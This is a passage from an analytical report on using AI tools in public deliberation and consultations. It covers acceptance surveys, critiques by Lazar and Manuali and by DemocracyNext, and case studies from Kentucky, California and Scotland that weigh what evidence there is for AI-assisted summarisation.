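The German survey seems to conflict with earlier experiments in which participants liked having an AI facilitator. Both findings can be true, partly because a satisfaction survey covers only people who agreed to take part, often for pay, and leaves out anyone who stayed away because of the AI. An AI-run discussion can therefore have a higher satisfaction rate but fewer satisfied people. Suppose a town invites 1,000 people. If 474 join a human-run discussion and 80 per cent of them are satisfied, that makes 379 satisfied people. If 400 join an AI-run discussion and 90 per cent are satisfied, that makes 360.

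People also judge different things before and after using an AI facilitator. When they read the invitation, they have little to go on except AI's general reputation. Afterward, they can judge whether the facilitator interrupted them or helped the group. Low expectations may even increase satisfaction if the experience is better than people feared.

That kind of satisfaction might come from novelty and fade. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to AI or human facilitators and following them through several meetings. People may tire of meetings whoever runs them, so only a faster drop in satisfaction in the AI groups would suggest a novelty effect. The test should include a visible mistake by the AI and a decision that goes against some participants, since acceptance matters most then. To measure whether AI facilitation keeps people away, researchers could send real invitations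 that mention either AI or human facilitation and count who turns up, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also suggest.

*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a local assembly in Germany whose members could question a chatbot about what the experts had told them. Researchers surveyed the members before, during and after the process. These surveys can track changes of opinion within one assembly, but it takes longer to see whether people still accept a tool once it has become ordinary.

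More experience with AI may not be enough to remove the penalty. In the German survey, the gap in interest was only 0.03 smaller for each extra point on a scale of how often people used AI, so even a three-point difference would correspond to a gap less than a third smaller. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how the same people's interest would change as they used AI more. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think attitudes could worsen if AI takes people's jobs, improve if it makes people better off, or matter less as AI becomes normal.

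### Whether a loser can contest the result

Some objections would remain even if the penalty disappeared, because they concern how a decision-making process should treat people. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) judge proposed uses of LLMs by six values that democracy serves.

| Value | What democracy provides | How an LLM could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has equal standing in the decision | A summary amplifies some voices over others |
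| Authorisation | Citizens control those who act for them | A summary omits or invents important details |
| Participation | Citizens take part in political life, which is good in itself | An agent takes part in their place |
| Conciliation | People with opposed interests can live together | Losers cannot inspect how the model reached the result |
| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with one another | Agents work from fixed preferences |
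| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many people know | A summary misses a rare but valuable idea |

Lazar and Manuali's main objection concerns conciliation, which means giving the losing side a reason to accept defeat. A majority vote does this because anyone can see how the votes produced the result. If an LLM produces the result, the losers cannot inspect how it did so, and running the model again might give a different answer. They also cannot rule out that the model's bias or someone's hidden instructions affected the result. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling conflicts of interest must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that LLMs do not meet these criteria and arguably never will.

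Many of these systems, including the Habermas Machine, leave the final vote to people, so a loser could ask for a recount, but the objection still applies to the drafts that the AI eliminates before that vote. A human drafting committee can be opaque too. However, Lazar and Manuali argue, in discussing summaries, that people can be held responsible for their errors and that the biases of different people tend to cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias in a vast number of cases. This is a good reason to set a higher standard for the model than for an official.

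Openness could meet part of the objection. If a council used a publicly available model and published its exact settings and inputs, people on the losing side could rerun it to check for tampering. The rerun would not explain why the model ranked one draft above another. A transparent vote does not satisfy everyone who loses either. Some of Fulay's participants said a bare majority was not a reason, and wanted to know why a proposal had failed or to have a chance to revise it.

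Lazar and Manuali also doubt that public debate lacks proposals for compromise. They think agreement usually fails because of competing interests, which are missing from experiments where participants discuss matters that hardly affect them. Almost any method might look good under those conditions. This criticism applies to much of the research on AI mediation. It is a reason to run tougher tests, but not evidence that the tools would fail them.

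They do accept that AI summaries could help governments make better use of public comments, if researchers first work out what a good summary requires and test for it. They see the most promise in the "informal public sphere", where citizens discuss politics without making official decisions. There, LLMs could translate, find information, moderate discussions and reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism.

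Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no sharp boundary between formal and informal, and the informal side is not necessarily safer. Consulting a chatbot at home is informal, yet experiments show that chatbots can shift opinions by several points. Nobody can appeal against that influence as they could against a summary published by the council. A better test may be whether people can discover and correct the AI's influence before it affects the decision. To meet this test, the town would tell residents where it used AI, publish the comments alongside the summary, allow time for objections, and let a named official change the text before the council votes.

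### Who controls the model

An official can correct a summary but probably not the model that wrote it. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by the research and action institute DemocracyNext, warn against making deliberation dependent on models from a few companies. Assemblies that relied on these models would struggle to continue if prices rose sharply or a political dispute cut off access. A supplier could also unintentionally affect decisions in every council using its model at once, for example if an update made the model give less space to unusual arguments.

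Ovadya and colleagues compare organisations that run deliberative processes to companies that supply election systems. Relying on an outside supplier is easier to defend when officials can check its work, as they can by recounting paper ballots. The nearest equivalent for an AI summary is to keep the original comments and enough staff to read a sample of them.

Chwalisz and colleagues propose investing in open models and public ones, such as Spain's ALIA and a Swiss public AI cooperative. They concede these may be expensive and perform worse at first. A council that ran its own model could decide when to update it, but residents would then have to trust the council, which may have its own interest in the result. The model would still have biases from its training data, so it would need independent checks whoever ran it.

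Another response is to give the public a say in how companies build their models. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. By the standards of Ovadya and colleagues, this process arguably informed the company's decision without binding it. The company still chose which of the public's principles to use, so citizens who distrust a supplier's power would have reason to want more say than this.

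### What citizens stop practising

Chwalisz and colleagues are mainly concerned about the effect on citizens. An assembly produces recommendations, but it also exercises its members' "deliberative muscles", the researchers' term for abilities that weaken without use. They list seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean the courage to share feelings, tolerate conflict and take in the weight of other people's experiences.

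Chwalisz and colleagues use a distinction from David Krakauer to judge a tool's effect on these abilities. A tool is complementary if people keep the underlying ability when the tool is gone, as people who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it. It is competitive if the ability declines. Transcription and translation tools save time and barely weaken these abilities. Having AI draft a summary gives members less practice, but that may be worthwhile if they then question and revise the draft. Chwalisz and colleagues think that if AI takes over making sense of a discussion or facilitating it, the exercise is no longer deliberation. They make the same objection to AI agents that speak for citizens, and to consensus statements that people reach without meeting.

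How organisers use a tool also matters. Assemblies in Japan have used an app called Cartographer between an expert's talk and the members' own discussion. Each member enters what they think and what they do not yet understand, and the group then reviews the answers together. Members still have to think for themselves, which they would not have to do if a chatbot supplied their positions.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, as Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have not tested most of these tools by taking them away, so Chwalisz and colleagues have to reason about their probable effects. Some practitioners report that groups lose energy when AI takes over the summarizing, but this is an impression, and professional facilitators have a stake in the matter. One of the paper's co-authors also runs Dembrane, a company whose software is among its examples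 of complementary use.

Existing experiments provide only suggestive evidence. Li's experiment with a reflection chatbot was a very short version of Krakauer's test, and the Finnish trial of automated moderators did not show whether people became better at running discussions themselves.

Supporters of mass deliberation can reply that a small assembly gives practice to very few people. Fifty people meeting for ten days and a thousand meeting for half a day both spend 500 person-days deliberating. Chwalisz and colleagues expect the smaller group to exercise its deliberative abilities more thoroughly, but the other 950 people get no practice. Which arrangement leaves a town better at deliberating is an empirical question, and Chwalisz and colleagues call for long-term studies that measure these abilities during and after a process.

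They also apply their standard to human facilitators. A professional who does all the work can leave a group just as dependent as an AI would, so they want experienced facilitators to train citizens to take over. AI could help by drafting discussion guides or privately telling a new facilitator which participants have not yet spoken. This might also ease the shortage of facilitators that Landemore wants AI to fill, while keeping people in the role.

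Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that decisions are more legitimate when the process strengthens these abilities. Perceived legitimacy, at least, may depend only weakly on them. Fulay's display increased users' trust in the outcome, although they listened to an average of about six minutes of recordings and exchanged no arguments with anyone. It did not clearly make them more willing to talk to the people they had heard, which neighbours would need to do if the car ban caused problems later.

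## What happened when public bodies used these tools

Public bodies have begun using AI in real consultations, where officials have to decide what to do with the result. Four of these consultations, in the United States and Scotland, are documented well enough to trace what people said through to what officials did. None had a comparison group without AI, so any claim that AI improved a decision has to rest on other evidence, such as the order of events.

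| Process | Who could take part | Number who did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren County, Kentucky: 25-year plan (2025) | Anyone who lived, worked or spent time there | 7,890 | Grouped and summarised ideas |
| California: recovery from the Los Angeles fires (2025) | Affected residents who signed up | Over 900 | Found themes and helped draft policy options |
| California: government efficiency (2025) | State employees | 1,469 | Labelled comments by theme |
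| Scotland: rules for cosmetic procedures (2024–25) | Anyone | 2,207 | Proposed themes and sorted responses into them |

### A 25-year plan for a Kentucky county

Warren County, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. According to PBS, its elected head, Doug Gorman, first planned to consult about 100 community leaders, who would each ask four or five people they knew. This plan would have reached perhaps 600 people. Then Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, approached him about Sensemaker, its new tool for analysing large amounts of text.

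The county and its partners ran a website for about a month in February and March 2025, where residents proposed ideas and voted on other people's through Polis, an opinion-mapping platform. After the conversation closed, Sensemaker grouped the ideas by theme, measured how much agreement each attracted and produced a public report, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. That report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 1,034,868 votes. Gorman told PBS that 23 people come when he holds a town hall on these topics, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. The website drew more than 300 times as many, although voting online takes less commitment than attending a meeting.

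Sensemaker cannot have caused that turnout, because it started only after voting ended. An earlier Polis conversation in the same town attracted over 2,000 people and nearly 250,000 votes, according to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*. That is about 125 votes per person, compared with 131 in 2025. Participants in 2025 were therefore about as active as before, but there were nearly four times as many. Publicity or the choice of topic could explain the increase.

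Residents also submitted more ideas than anyone could judge. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that they had submitted about 5,500 statements with a week to go. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* gives the final number of ideas as 3,940, so more than a quarter of submissions never reached the analysis. The average participant voted on only about 3 per cent of the ideas that did. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News in *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80 per cent positive feedback, but that percentage covers only the people who voted on it.

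The figures on speed come from the supplier. Jigsaw writes of insights "in minutes rather than months", whereas Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tools saved an average of 28 days of work. Google Cloud also reports that 83 per cent of surveyed residents expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. None of its headline results concerns the accuracy of the summary.

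The results then went to eight groups of volunteers working on subjects such as housing and public health. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the groups combined the public's ideas with their own. A consultancy and a steering committee condensed the groups' recommendations into nine priority initiatives, which they presented to the county's governing body in April 2026. One initiative includes developing the riverfront, which fits the vote. Others are harder to connect to it, such as the first, a coordinated effort to tell the region's story. Residents had emphasised better roads and traffic flow, but the short descriptions of the nine initiatives do not mention traffic. The closest they come is a promise to address "workforce transportation needs".

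The volunteers mixed two sources of ideas, so the plan does not show which initiatives they would have proposed anyway. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action on the results "the real test". The 2026 plan consists of recommendations, and it is too early to say whether the county will act on them.

### Fire recovery in Los Angeles

Engaged California is a programme for online public discussion run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI). Its first topic was recovery from the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025. Participants were unpaid volunteers, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

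In the first phase, which ended in May 2025, participants rated the importance of ten topics and left 1,289 comments. Staff used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for themes. They tried different prompts and concentrated on answers that came up often across them, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*. This protects against one badly worded prompt, but not against a bias that the model shows with every prompt. Specialists in policy, disaster relief and community work then used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options.

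Participants discussed these options online and cast 3,977 votes, an average of about 209 per option. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* lists the five winners. Burying power lines came first, with 92 per cent average support. The others were better water systems for firefighting, stronger emergency communications, a directory of financial help, and dedicated teams to speed up building permits.

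Few people who had lived through the fires would oppose any of these. The first phase had exposed disagreements over whether to allow denser housing, whether new homes should use natural gas, and who should pay for repairing and improving infrastructure. Engaged California had said that the deliberation would address these trade-offs. Yet the top priority was to bury power lines, with no decision on who would pay.

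Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, praises the pilot for being quick and civil, but says a short exchange of written messages is generally not enough to resolve complex trade-offs. Weinberg thinks the format made sense for this pilot because many participants were displaced and had recently been through a trauma. Weinberg also recommends more representative recruitment, payment for participants and independent evaluation. Weinberg is a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, one of the pilot's partners, so the criticisms are more credible than the praise.

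The state presents a long list of government actions as responses to residents' priorities, but some had other causes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order to speed up burying power lines in March 2025, the month the first phase began and well before anyone voted on the 19 options. Los Angeles County reformed its emergency alerts, but LAist reports that the county's supervisors acted on the recommendations of a separate investigation into failures during the fires. The consultation may have encouraged officials to continue with these measures, but it cannot have prompted the power line order and was probably not the main reason for the alert reforms.

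### A ranking that California had to abandon

ODI's second consultation asked state employees how to make government more efficient. It ran for ten weeks in late 2025 and drew 2,477 comments. The original plan was to have an LLM extract every proposed solution, count how often each occurred and publish the most popular.

*How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* reports that the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) abandoned its plan to produce a ranking from employees' comments. Employees wrote long answers full of context, acronyms and overlapping ideas, and the LLM could not reduce them to items that matched well enough to count. ODI instead sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes and published the whole labelled collection for readers to explore.

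Researchers first categorised a random sample of comments by hand to build the list of themes. An LLM applied the themes to the remaining comments, and data engineers compared its labels with the researchers'. They found that the LLM sometimes gave a confusing comment all 65 subthemes, while most comments received four or fewer. More detailed instructions helped, and staff labelled the last difficult cases themselves. ODI does not say how accurate the final labels were.

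The checks probably prevented a worse outcome. A list of top solutions would have looked more useful to a busy official than 65 subthemes, and readers could not easily have told that the counts behind it were unreliable. But without the intended ranking, officials must decide for themselves which ideas in the published collection deserve attention. ODI says employees' ideas are already informing several state programmes, but gives no example of a decision that changed.

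### Sorting responses in Scotland

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help analyse them. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as Botox injections.

The Consult tool proposed themes for each question, and officials edited and approved them. An LLM then matched every written answer to one or more themes. Scottish Government officials report in *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* that a member of staff read every response and corrected the matches where necessary.

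Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, measured how much the staff changed. They work for the Incubator, so this is the developer's own evaluation, though a detailed one. Staff left the themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The average F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.76. It combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer decides on A and C, these shares are 1/2 and 1, and

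F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3.

In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult seems nearly as consistent with a person as another person would be. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. Some probably accepted doubtful labels that they would not have chosen themselves, which would inflate Consult's score. The humans had the easier task of correcting the AI's work, although BBC News' *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reported "nearly identical" results from humans "set the same task".

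Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes than on individual labels, because policymakers mostly look at which concerns are most common. On most questions, themes moved by less than one place on average after the corrections, but the order at the top could still change. On the question they use as an illustration, Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for another, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329, so an official who relied on Consult alone would have named the wrong theme as the most common.

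Consult was weakest at identifying ideas outside its list of themes. It assigned the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers assigned it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way to record a negative comment, but others marked reasons that the list did not cover. The reviewers later found many of these reasons in Consult's original, longer list, so the omissions came partly from how people and the AI had shortened it together. Groups of people and AI can lose information when work passes between them, even if each side does its part fairly well.

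The Scottish Government later planned a licensing scheme and a bill that would restrict riskier procedures to clinical settings and set a minimum age of 18, according to *Scottish Government Confirms Legislation to Regulate Non-Surgical Cosmetic Procedures Following Consultation*. Consult was one of many influences on these proposals. Officials also drew on an expert group and met health professionals, regulators and small businesses. They held two events for 71 practitioners without healthcare qualifications, who stood to lose most from the new rules and whose views had featured less in the original proposals. If the final proposals treat those practitioners more fairly, that may be due more to the meetings than to Consult.

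### Faster analysis, but no proof of better decisions

Speed is the best-supported benefit in these cases, although nobody timed a similar team working without AI. Scottish officials said Consult saved them a lot of time and let them concentrate on what the responses meant for policy. They still read every response, so it mostly saved them the work of labelling. But approving the themes was so demanding that Makinson and colleagues concluded the process would be unsustainable for future consultations. The reviewers would prefer to check only some of the responses next time, which would save much more time but weaken the check that revealed the missing themes.

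The evidence on scale is weaker, because being able to process more comments does not lead more people to write them. In 2026 Engaged California opened a consultation on AI to every resident of a state of about 39 million people. The questionnaire stayed open for eight weeks (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). Just over 2,700 people took part, including in the live discussions that followed (Engaged California, *What we heard*). Warren County had drawn nearly three times as many from a far smaller population. ODI's director, Jeffery Marino, told Government Technology that the insights depend on the quality of the state's outreach. In Scotland, staff were able to read all 2,207 responses, so that trial did not test Consult on the very large consultations where it would be most useful.

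None of the four cases shows that using AI led to a better decision, or even a different one. AI could improve decisions by giving officials time to think or by pointing out concerns they had not expected, and Scottish reviewers felt that starting from themes in the responses, rather than their own expectations, reduced bias. The order of events can rule out some claims of influence, as it does for the Los Angeles power lines. On the Kentucky riverfront, what officials did matched what residents wanted, which is consistent with influence but does not establish it.

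Vague results make influence even harder to trace. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support in the AI consultation: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. These themes are so broad that almost any future law on AI could count as a response to one of them.

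A bill to make Engaged California permanent would improve the records by requiring ODI to report each year who took part and what happened to earlier recommendations. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), two committees approved the bill unanimously. ODI expected to cover its own costs from existing resources, but other agencies might together need more than $150,000 a year to supply information and help with outreach, which they would still have to do even with AI.

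Follow-up reports would show which recommendations officials adopted, but not whether they would have done the same without being asked. Officials could show this by recording their preferred decision before reading any responses and explaining afterwards what changed. To isolate the effect of the AI, a government could give the same responses to two teams, one with the tool and one without. People who did not know which team had used AI could then compare the recommendations and check them against a sample of the original comments. Governments keep the responses, so they could run this test on a closed consultation.
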